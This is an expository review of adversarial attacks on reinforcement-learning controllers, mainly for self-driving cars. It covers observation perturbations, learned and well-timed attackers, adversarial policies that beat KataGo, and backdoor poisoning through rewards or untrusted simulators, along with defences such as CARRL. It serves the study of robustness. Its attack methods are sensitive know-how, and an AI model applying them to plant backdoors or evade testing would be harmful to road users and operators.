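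### What memory can recover

These results cover controllers that act only on their current observation. In the three-state example, a controller that knew its starting state could ignore its sensors, count its own moves and earn the full 100. On the grid, Zhang and colleagues fixed the attacker's strategy and computed a policy that removed almost all of the attacker's effect with only eight memory states, but this policy was tailored to that one attacker. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents the first algorithm for approximate equilibria between an attacker and a controller with memory, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

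A controller can also use memory to list every true state consistent with its observations and actions so far, then choose the action with the best worst-case outcome across those states. Suppose the attacker can misreport an oncoming car's distance by up to 10 metres. A reading of 60 metres then means the car is between 50 and 70 metres away, and the controller acts as if it were at 50. This assumption is correct if the attacker has added the full 10 metres. If nobody is attacking, the controller passes up gaps in traffic it could have used.

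In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that in simple simulated tasks, most of the protection came from applying the worst-case rule at run time, and comparatively little from using worst-case values in training. On a small grid, the rule was too cautious when there was no attacker, because the list of possible states rarely narrowed to one.

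### How much return a changed action can cost

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper also has a bound on the return an attacker can take away. It uses the *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a controller waits with probability 0.9 in the true state and 0.8 in the false one, the distance is 0.1. The bound is

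$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

where $V$ is the value without an attack. If the attacker can barely change the action probabilities, the loss of return must be small.

The bound is useful only when the distance is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802. The return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound therefore improves on that limit only when the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 1 percent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha$ is 182, the largest possible loss is 20, and the threshold is about 11 percent.

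The published constant is slightly too small because the first term in the proof is missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The corrected constant is $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The threshold then becomes exactly $1 - \gamma$, or 1 percent and 10 percent respectively.

A two-state example shows that the correction is necessary. In the good state, the right action earns 1 and keeps the system there, while the wrong action earns −1 at that step and every step after. The controller never takes the wrong action when it observes the good state, but takes it 10% of the time when it observes the bad state, so the attacker always shows it the bad state. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the return from the good state falls from 2 to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The maximum loss is 0.6 under the published formula and 0.8 under the corrected one.

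The same example shows why the threshold is so low. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards over roughly the next 100 steps dominate the return. A 1 percent chance of a wrong action at each step means about one wrong action in that time, and in this example the system does not recover from it. The loss is about 100, half of the maximum. If the wrong action instead gave a single reward of −1 and the system then recovered, the same 1 percent chance would lead to a loss of only 2. The bound has to cover both cases, so it overestimates the loss for systems that recover and is fairly accurate for those that do not, such as a vehicle that has collided.

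The condition would be hard for a realistic controller to meet. Suppose the left-turn controller draws its action from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A distance of 1 percent then corresponds to shifting the average action by 0.0025, or about 0.02 metres per second squared of acceleration. For a DQN controller, which always takes its highest-rated action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees no loss if the attacker can never change the action, and otherwise it guarantees nothing. The bound has been more useful as a guide to training, where Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on this distance. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the same distance to study how removing network weights affects robustness.

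### Learning the worst attack

A walking robot has too many states to list, but an attacker can approximate the worst case by learning it. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker without access to the victim's weights or gradients. The attacker does have to run the victim many times, which requires much more access than the 20 recordings that Fan and colleagues used.

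Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained such attackers with PPO against four simulated robots. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the attacker into two parts. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the victim's action, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradients to find the observation that pushes the action furthest that way. The table gives average returns of ordinary PPO controllers. The earlier attack is the one that uses the attacker's own Q-function.

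| Robot (budget) | No attack | Earlier attack | Learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The earlier attack could make Ant and HalfCheetah stop, but planning ahead let the learned attackers make them run backwards, which produced negative returns.

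Dividing the work between a director and an actor helps most when observations are images. A single learned attacker must choose a value for every pixel, while the director for an Atari game chooses among at most 18 actions. Against a DQN controller for RoadRunner, the single attacker lowered the average score from 46,278 to 43,615, hardly better than random noise, while the director and actor lowered it to zero. But the budget in that test was 0.0005, which is again too small a change for an 8-bit image to store. The two-part attack also needs the victim's weights, and it was weaker on HalfCheetah in the table.

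Stronger attacks also revealed weaknesses in controllers that had seemed robust. An Ant controller trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty still had a return of 2,511 under the single learned attacker, but −1,296 under Sun and colleagues' attack. Both methods can in theory find the worst attacker, but in practice training may stop short of it, so the true worst-case return could be lower than any yet measured.

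The two main families of attack are now learned attackers and attacks that follow the gradient at each step. A newer type of attack learns from whole sequences of perturbations and needs examples of attacks that already work well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to improve on this newer type.

### A few well-chosen moments

An attacker who alters every observation does more work than necessary and is easier to detect. In the 30-step left turn, there are about a billion ways to choose which steps to attack. Allowing at most five attacked steps, as Wei and colleagues did in their tests, still leaves about 174,000. Searching them all is impractical, so the early attacks used simple rules of thumb.

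Lin and colleagues measured how strongly the controller preferred one action at each step:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

The attack pushed the controller towards its least preferred action, but only when $c$, the strength of the controller's preference among actions, exceeded a threshold. The reasoning is that a well-trained controller has a strong preference when the choice matters. In Pong, the preference is weak while the ball is far away and strong when it is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25 percent of steps on average did as much damage as attacking all of them.

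In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong controller only when its value estimate indicated that it would soon score. Altering about 120 frames per episode this way did far more damage than altering 125 frames, one in every ten. They also tried computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between, which worked as well as recomputing it for every frame. An attacker with a slow computer can therefore attack continuously, at least in a game where successive images look much alike.

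Both rules select moments when a mistake would do immediate harm, so they can miss mistakes that lead to trouble later. In their second attack, Lin and colleagues planned a sequence of actions to bring the game to a chosen target state. They used a learned model to predict future video frames, tested 2,000 possible action sequences and refined the best of them over several rounds. They then altered the current image so that the controller took the first action in the plan, and planned again from the result. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70 percent of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer a controller, but because the targets were states that random play had reached, it doesn't show that an attacker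 can cause a particular disaster.

How much timing matters depends on the machine. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tests an attacker that learns when to jam the signals of a linear-quadratic regulator, the classical design described earlier. On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the learned timing was no better than jamming from the start. On a simulated quadrotor, 31 control steps of jamming were enough in 95 percent of episodes if the attacker split them up well, while jamming continuously from the start took more than 80. Classical controllers can also fail under a well-timed attack, though jamming removes information and does not exploit a network's sensitivity to small changes.

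The *ARB4WM* benchmark of Zhang, Tan and colleagues also includes attacks on every $n$-th frame, designed to find how infrequent these attacks can be and still destabilise a controller with memory.

### Measuring how fast trajectories separate

After a brief attack ends, the controller again receives accurate observations, but the world is in a slightly different state. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* measures how quickly such a difference grows or shrinks:

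$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \, \lim_{|\delta_0| \to 0} \, \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a tiny initial difference between two trajectories, in the direction that grows fastest, and $\delta_t$ is the difference after $t$ steps. In the earlier model, the exponent is about 0.095 when $k = 1.1$ and about −0.105 when $k = 0.9$. A positive exponent means the difference grows exponentially. If the trajectories still stay within a limited region, the system is usually *chaotic*, though *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that a system with an unstable balance point can have a positive exponent without being chaotic.

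Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for controllers trained with SAC, Dreamer V3 and TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. In seven simulated tasks, they shifted the starting state by 0.0001 and tracked the resulting differences for 1,000 steps. Without control, the exponent was zero in every task. In the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable motion, while Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic motion. In the four harder tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, all three produced chaotic motion.

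In one test with SAC, with no attacker and no randomness in the simulator, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed its motion after about 50 steps and substantially changed the total reward. For Dreamer V3 on the same walking task, the Lyapunov exponent was 0.161 per step, so a small difference grows tenfold about every 14 steps. A sensor ten times as accurate would therefore extend reliable prediction by only about 14 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the reciprocal of the exponent, here about 6 steps, as a rough horizon for useful prediction, although a very small initial error takes several times as long to become important.

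A chaotic controller can still perform well. Dreamer V3 averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000 on the walking task, and two walkers can be out of step while both walk well. But a chaotic controller is harder to check by example, because a start that differs by a fraction of a degree can lead to a quite different path. A negative exponent would not prove that a controller can resist attack, since the exponent describes the effect of tiny one-off differences and an attacker can make larger changes at every step.

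Training can reduce the exponent. Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging predictions to Dreamer V3, which lowered the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 when the walker had to stand, but only from 0.161 to 0.141 when it had to walk. The controllers were also more robust to random sensor noise in four of six tasks. *GIFT* (2026) reports a larger reduction, by about a factor of ten, after fine-tuning controllers already trained with SAC and PPO.

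## Attacks through other agents' behaviour and through training

An attacker who cannot access a car's sensors can still influence its controller by driving another car nearby. The victim's observations remain accurate, but the attacker's driving changes what there is to observe. An attacker with access to training can plant a weakness in the controller's weights before the manufacturer installs it. In both cases the sensor readings agree with the world and with one another, so a consistency check that would catch a falsified distance would not detect either attack.

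### A frozen victim is part of the environment

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to make a particular opponent fail. They point out that in safety-critical systems, engineers normally validate a controller and then freeze its weights so that further training cannot introduce new faults. This is sensible, but it also gives an attacker a fixed target.

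Suppose the next state depends on the victim's action $a$ and on the action $b$ of an agent the attacker controls. If the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, its actions can be averaged out:

$$p_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the attacker takes action $b$ in state $s$. The victim's action no longer appears in it, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, like friction, and train with any standard algorithm. Attackers that learn to falsify observations train the same way, but here $b$ is a physical movement that has to obey the laws of physics and the rules of the game.

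Gleave and colleagues attacked humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by *self-play*, in which a controller practises against earlier versions of its opponent. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The attacking controllers trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Their only reward came at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

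### Winning without standing up

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 percent of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and it won because the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would defeat the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that stayed still each won less than 1 percent of the time, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough and the adversary's particular postures mattered. The evidence was weaker in a second game, a penalty shoot-out, where random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 percent of the time against some victims.

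To test how the postures worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99 percent of episodes, so the blocker had not been winning by physically getting in the way. Against the normal blocker, the blindfold made the runner worse, and it lost 78 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, since it can always ignore it, but the trained network had learned to use the blocker's position without learning when to disregard it.

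The attack was weaker where the rules limited the attacker's movements. In a sumo game between humanoids, a player who falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of episodes. The attacker won 62 and 45 percent of episodes against two other victims, less than the best normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule in the attacker's favour by counting a fall before any contact as a loss, when the original game treated it as a draw.

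The attackers did much worse when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids in the sumo ring. The victim observes an opponent's joint positions as 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. Gleave and colleagues take the attackers' worse results as evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker influences more of its inputs, which fits the arithmetic for small perturbations. But an ant is also much harder to knock over than a humanoid, and comparing only these two bodies cannot show which difference explains the result.

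Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under half to 57 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining was some progress, since it seems to have stopped strange postures from disrupting the runner's play, but it left the runner vulnerable to a more ordinary obstacle.

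### A superhuman Go program that loses to a poor player

The humanoids were not especially good at their games, so better training might have removed the weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how play might continue. When the search examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

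The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started as a random network and learned from games against KataGo rather than against itself. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

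The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the scoring rules used in computer Go. It got KataGo to pass, ending the game, when the attacker was ahead under those rules. Human players would have scored the same positions as wins for KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

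This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. General skill at Go cannot explain these wins, because the attacker loses to human amateurs while KataGo beats professionals.

The same weakness exists in other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. People can exploit it more reliably. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how co-author Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server,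 playing unaided. Thousands of enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but apparently none had noticed the flaw, even though it is simple enough to teach. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, but a retrained attacker could still beat it.

### From the board to the road

KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so its mistake did not come from noisy or missing information. Better sensors would not protect a car from a blind spot of this kind. The result also shows that a controller can practise against millions of opponents in self-play and still not meet every serious threat. KataGo's training opponents played like KataGo itself and rarely built the dangerous rings.

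The Go results are much weaker evidence of how easily someone could exploit such a blind spot in traffic. A Go attacker can place a stone on almost any empty point and has hundreds of moves to prepare the trap, whereas a car's inertia limits how it can move and a left turn takes only seconds. However, a controller on the road has no time to examine thousands of possible continuations before each action, so search would help it less than it helped KataGo.

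Go is also a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The best policy in such a game guarantees a minimum result against every opponent, so a victim that does worse than this minimum must have a flaw. Driving is not zero-sum, because both drivers normally want to avoid a crash, and a driver who does not mind crashing can harm even a perfect driver. Gleave and colleagues therefore left driving out of their experiments.

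Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second and an attacker cuts in 5 metres ahead of the victim, then brakes as hard as the victim can. If the victim needs half a second to respond, the victim covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the attacker whatever its policy. A crash caused by an adversarial driver is therefore evidence against a controller only if a competent driver would have avoided it.

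*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to situations that are not zero-sum. The attackers are bystanders with no part in the victim's task and no knowledge of its reward. They are instead rewarded for outcomes anyone could observe, such as damage to the victim and delay to its task. In a simple driving simulator, three adversarial cars cut the success rate of three victim cars on a highway from 100 to 12 percent, and that of a single victim car at an intersection from 72 to 28 percent.

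Extra traffic alone could explain part of this. Peng and colleagues also trained attackers with an older kind of reward, and on the highway these lowered success by about 25 percentage points, compared with 90 for the new kind, so the way the cars drove mattered more there than their number. At the intersection the two reductions were closer, at 30 points for the older reward and 45 for the new one, so extra traffic may explain more of that result. Neither comparison shows how many of the failures a good driver would have avoided.

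The question matters more now that developers also train driving controllers by self-play. *CounterPlay* (2026) reviews this work and describes Gigaflow, whose driving policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which it controlled all the cars. Gigaflow varied the rewards so that some cars drove cautiously and others assertively, which made the training more diverse, but none was trained to find the policy's weaknesses. Other studies have found that policies trained by self-play can break traffic rules or adopt conventions that do not fit human driving.

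### Corrupting what a controller learns from

An attacker can plant a more dependable weakness through *poisoning*, which means altering the data a controller learns from. In reinforcement learning, these data are the observations, actions and rewards that pass between the controller and its environment during training.

The simplest aim of poisoning is to make the controller perform badly. Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir did this in a simulator run by Duckietown, a platform for teaching robotics with small self-driving vehicles. The controller they attacked learned with PPO to follow a lane using camera images. When they perturbed the images during training, the vehicle drove in circles, and when they tampered with the rewards, it drove the wrong way. A single test drive would expose either fault, so this kind of poisoning mostly threatens developers who keep training a controller after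 deploying it.

A *backdoor* is harder to notice, because the controller misbehaves only when a chosen *trigger* is present. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, gave the first demonstration in deep reinforcement learning and set out what a backdoor has to achieve. Let $R(\pi, E)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the ordinary environment $E$, and let $\tilde{E}$ be the same environment with the trigger added. If $\pi^*$ is a normally trained policy and $\tilde{\pi}$ the poisoned one, the attacker wants

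$$R(\tilde{\pi}, E) \approx R(\pi^*, E), \qquad R(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{E}) \ll R(\pi^*, E), \qquad R(\pi^*, \tilde{E}) \approx R(\pi^*, E)$$

The first condition requires the poisoned controller to perform normally when the trigger is absent, and the second requires it to fail when the trigger appears. The third requires that the trigger not harm a clean controller, which rules out triggers that would defeat any controller, such as a sheet of cardboard over the camera.

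*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that are marks in a single observation from those that are patterns unfolding over several steps. A trigger can also be another agent's behaviour. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, in which the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by an opponent. At a junction, the equivalent would be a driver who speeds up and brakes in a prearranged rhythm. Such an attacker would need no access to the victim's sensors on the road, and would not have to search for a weakness as Gleave and colleagues did.

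### How a controller learns a trigger

Training algorithms use rewards in the same way whether they come from the designer or an attacker. Kiourti and colleagues added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to a few of the images used to train a controller to play Atari games. When the patch was present, they changed the reward to 1 if the controller took the attacker's chosen action and to −1 otherwise. The network learned to associate the patch with that action, much as it learned to associate an approaching ball with moving the paddle.

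The attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training images, or 0.025 percent. When the patch was in the image, the poisoned controllers chose the attacker's action 99 to 100 percent of the time. In the game Breakout, they lost a life after 20 to 26 images on average, roughly the time between two hits of the ball, while a clean controller shown the same patch lasted 723 images. Without the patch, the poisoned controllers lasted between 621 and 741 images and the clean one 613, so ordinary play did not reveal the poisoning.

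A fixed bonus does not always work. Suppose an attacker wants the left-turning car to accelerate into traffic whenever it sees a trigger, and uses the same rewards of 1 and −1. Accelerating then earns 2 more than waiting at that step. But the car can lose about 25 in later rewards if it crashes early in the episode, so training would still favour waiting. A large enough bonus might overcome this, at the risk of changing how the car drives when the trigger is absent. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that for some tasks no fixed bonus can both teach the triggered behaviour and preserve normal behaviour. In one of their examples, the controller learns to take a slow route because it passes more places that give the bonus.

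The SleeperNets attack adjusts the reward according to what the controller would earn afterwards, so that later consequences no longer influence the triggered decision. It also compensates for the effect on the preceding step, so that the controller has no reason to seek out or avoid the trigger. In six simulated tasks, including merging onto a highway, the poisoned controllers took the attacker's action every time they saw the trigger and kept at least 96.5 percent of the normal return. A version of TrojDRL that did not interfere with the controller's actions succeeded 57 percent of the time in the highway task. However, a SleeperNets attacker has to break into the machine that runs the training, read whole episodes and rewrite the rewards before the controller learns from them.

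### A backdoor hidden in a simulator

Even if a company secures its training machines, an attacker can compromise its controller through a third-party simulator. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without changing, or even seeing, the rewards. Their attack, Daze, relies on the fact that acting at random is a poor strategy in almost every task worth training for. If the trigger appears and the controller does not take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator briefly replaces the controller's actions with random ones. The resulting loss of reward is genuine, and the victim's own software calculates it. If the controller takes the chosen action, the simulation continues normally.

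Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and is also the best policy for the real task. A trained network only approximates the best policy. Even so, in three simulated robot tasks with an artificial trigger, an extra number added to the observation, the controllers took the chosen action 92 to 98 percent of the time, with little or no loss of normal return. In two further tasks, which used depth-camera images and a visual trigger, they did so 92 and 93 percent of the time in simulation, and normal return fell by about 5 and 11 percent respectively.

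Rathbun and colleagues then tested those two controllers on physical robots. In the first task, a small wheeled robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. It succeeded when the trigger was absent, but with the trigger in view it accelerated, hardly turned, and crashed. In the second, a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped it. These were demonstrations that did not measure a failure rate, but they are the closest match so far to the left turn.

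In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates on a physical robot. A TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, using a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The attacker could influence what the camera saw but not what the scanner measured, so the same patch appeared alongside different scanner readings on every run. They therefore trained the controller on many variants of the patch. The robot then carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour in 83.5 percent of trials with a patch, compared with 43.4 percent when the attack used a single fixed patch. Without a patch, it reached its goal in 89.1 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for a clean controller.

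The table shows how often each attack produced the chosen behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Task | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging, simulated | 57% | 100% | not tested |
| HalfCheetah, simulated | 20% | 3% | 92% (Daze) |
| Hopper, simulated | 26% | 8% | 94% (Daze) |
| TurtleBot3, physical | 35% | 21% | 84% (varied floor patch) |

Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results of the older attacks on their robot to changing camera conditions and scanner readings. The choice of task may matter too. SleeperNets was designed for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted it to continuous actions, which the TurtleBot3 also uses, its success rate in simulation ranged from zero to almost 100 percent depending on the task. The drop from 100 to 21 percent is between two different tasks, so it does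 not isolate how much a backdoor weakens between simulation and reality. Even so, a perfect score in a simulated highway task does not reliably predict how well an attack would work on a road.

The floor-patch attack also needs more access than its description suggests. Huang, Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but their procedure also pushes the network directly towards the chosen behaviour. That requires control of the training program, so the attacker would have to be someone like a supplier of ready-made controllers rather than an outsider.

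### Why a test drive finds nothing

Ordinary testing samples the situations a controller is likely to meet, and an attacker picks a trigger that is unlikely to be among them. If the trigger occurs by chance in one episode in 100,000, a test of 500 episodes has about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. In episodes without the trigger, the controller performs as well as a clean one. Searching for small harmful perturbations can also miss the trigger, because a trigger such as a floor patch changes a few pixels a great deal. A tester would have to guess the trigger's form. Whether inspecting the network can reveal the trigger without such a guess is a separate and difficult question.

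Monitoring training is more likely to catch some attacks. SleeperNets can require unusually large changes to the rewards, which a developer could look for. But Daze does not change the reward calculation, and its interference resembles *domain randomisation*, a standard technique in which developers vary a simulator's behaviour so that the controller copes better with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code engineers can read, though they admit that reading code is not infallible.

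A developer who buys a finished controller cannot monitor its training. *PNAct* (2025) considers users who outsource training or download a trained model from a third party, and who may then deploy it without further training. Even a controller that was trained cleanly can be compromised later, since *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents an attack that plants a backdoor by altering the weights of a finished network. A manufacturer therefore has to control the data and software used in training, and also who can modify the weights between the last training step and installation in the car.

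## What attacks on learned driving policies have shown

How much these attacks threaten real cars depends on how much of the driving a reinforcement-learning policy does. Copying recorded human driving is still the dominant way to train networks that drive from raw sensor data, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). The recordings contain few near-accidents, so a network that drifts off course soon reaches situations with no example to copy, and its errors compound.

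Reinforcement learning lets a network learn to recover from its own mistakes, and developers use it in several ways. Gigaflow and its successors learn entirely by self-play. Other developers start with a planner that imitates people and fine-tune it with rewards. Reinforcement learning from camera images is slow, so a newer approach first uses it to train a "teacher" on an exact list of nearby vehicles and lanes, then trains a camera-based network to copy the teacher. In a test by Rowe and colleagues, copying a teacher took about one three-thousandth as many simulated steps to reach a given driving score as reinforcement learning from images.

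*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy of this kind on public roads. Xiaomi's engineers used PPO to train a teacher in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, each based on recorded traffic. They tested the teacher on nuPlan, a benchmark that scores simulated driving from 0 to 100. In the three tests where other vehicles followed their recorded paths, it beat a replay of the human driver by 0.5 to 4 points. The engineers then used self-play to train a version on Xiaomi's own driving logs and ran it on a small fleet in real traffic.

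*DriveZero* includes a demonstration video from a crowded urban road as evidence of the road test. It gives no figures for distance driven or human interventions, and the engineers did not attack the policy. The paper also does not cover the cars Xiaomi sells, so it does not show how much any production car relies on reinforcement learning.

### Fooling a camera and fooling a policy

A self-driving car usually divides driving into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Planning chooses what the car should do next, and control turns that choice into throttle, brake and steering commands. In Xiaomi's test fleet, the learned policy chooses how quickly to change the acceleration and steering angle, while separate modules detect other vehicles, map the road and supply the route. The left-turn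 policy that Wei and colleagues attacked also takes a list of objects as input. A camera-based planner, such as the one Rowe and colleagues trained, combines perception and planning in one network.

Because of this division, a sticker might make a detector misplace an oncoming car by several metres without changing the policy's decision to wait. Altering the policy's input numbers directly can show that the policy is sensitive to them, but not that a sticker or projected light could produce those numbers. Xiaomi's engineers trained their road policy partly on recorded outputs from onboard perception, including its errors. This should help the policy handle ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would choose errors that such recordings seldom contain.

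### The left turn under attack

The attacker that caused the 82 percent collision rate at the left turn learned when to attack. At each step it receives the true observation, the action the victim is about to take, and the number of attacks it has left. It then decides whether to use one of its five attacks and, if so, which acceleration the gradient search should target.

Wei and colleagues' defence, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains the driver and an attacker in alternation. The attacker earns a reward only when the car collides. In most earlier defences, the attacker instead tried to minimise the driver's whole return, which also depends on speed. Such an attacker can succeed just by slowing the car down, so the driver may learn little about avoiding crashes.

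Because so few steps are attacked, ordinary training would mostly sample unattacked ones. CARRL therefore stores attacked and unattacked steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It also penalises the driver when its distribution of actions under attack differs too much from its distribution given the true observation.

Wei and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each trained controller. The table compares CARRL with ordinary PPO and SAC, with SAC-Lag (a version of SAC that limits safety cost), and with DARRL, an earlier defence that trains under continuous attack. If 200 metres is scaled to 1, the three budgets allow distance errors of 6, 10 and 14 metres.

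| Controller | Collisions, no attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | $\epsilon$ = 0.07 | Average speed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 13.0 m/s |
| SAC | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% | 12.8 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% | 12.7 m/s |
| DARRL | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 12.7 m/s |
| CARRL | 0.0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% | 11.0 m/s |

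CARRL's advantage at the two smaller budgets is large, but its collision rate rises almost ninefold between 0.05 and 0.07. A manufacturer relying on such a controller would need good evidence that false readings stay within the 0.05 budget. At 0.07, CARRL succeeded in 61.33 percent of episodes and collided in 38.67 percent, while SAC-Lag had exactly the reverse, with the same standard deviation of 0.29. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the figures at 0.07 need some caution.

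CARRL also drives about 15 percent more slowly than PPO when not under attack. Slower driving gives a car more time to correct a mistake, and it protected simulated cars from the attack built from 20 recordings. Lower speed probably does not explain all of CARRL's advantage, since SAC-Lag averaged 11.4 metres per second at the largest budget and still collided in 61 percent of episodes. Comparing CARRL with an ordinary controller limited to the same speed would help show how much of the advantage comes from slower driving.

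A more serious limitation is that the main test uses the same adversary as training. Wei and colleagues do not describe training a new attacker from scratch against the finished controller. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against their retrained humanoids, the attackers won at least as often as before, so a defence's success against a familiar opponent can be misleading.

Wei and colleagues ran one test without the limit of five attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.8 percent lower than that of a version trained under unlimited attack, but its success rate was also 6.5 percent lower, so more of its episodes must have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn. The attacker in this test was still a variant of the one used in training.

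### Attacks that build up over many steps

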